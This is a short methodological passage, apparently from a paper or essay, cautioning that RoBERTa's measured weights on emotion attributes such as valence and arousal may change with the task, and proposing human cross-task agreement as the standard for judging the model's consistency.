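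The same caution applies to attribute weights. Li and colleagues measured RoBERTa's weights on 27 tasks, all of which involved deciding whether a Reddit comment expressed a given emotion. In a different kind of task, the model could pick the odd one out of three emotions. If valence had the largest weight in one task and arousal in the other, neither order of attributes would hold for the model in general. Human weights change with the task too, so the fair standard for the model's consistency is how well people's own weights agree between the same two tasks.
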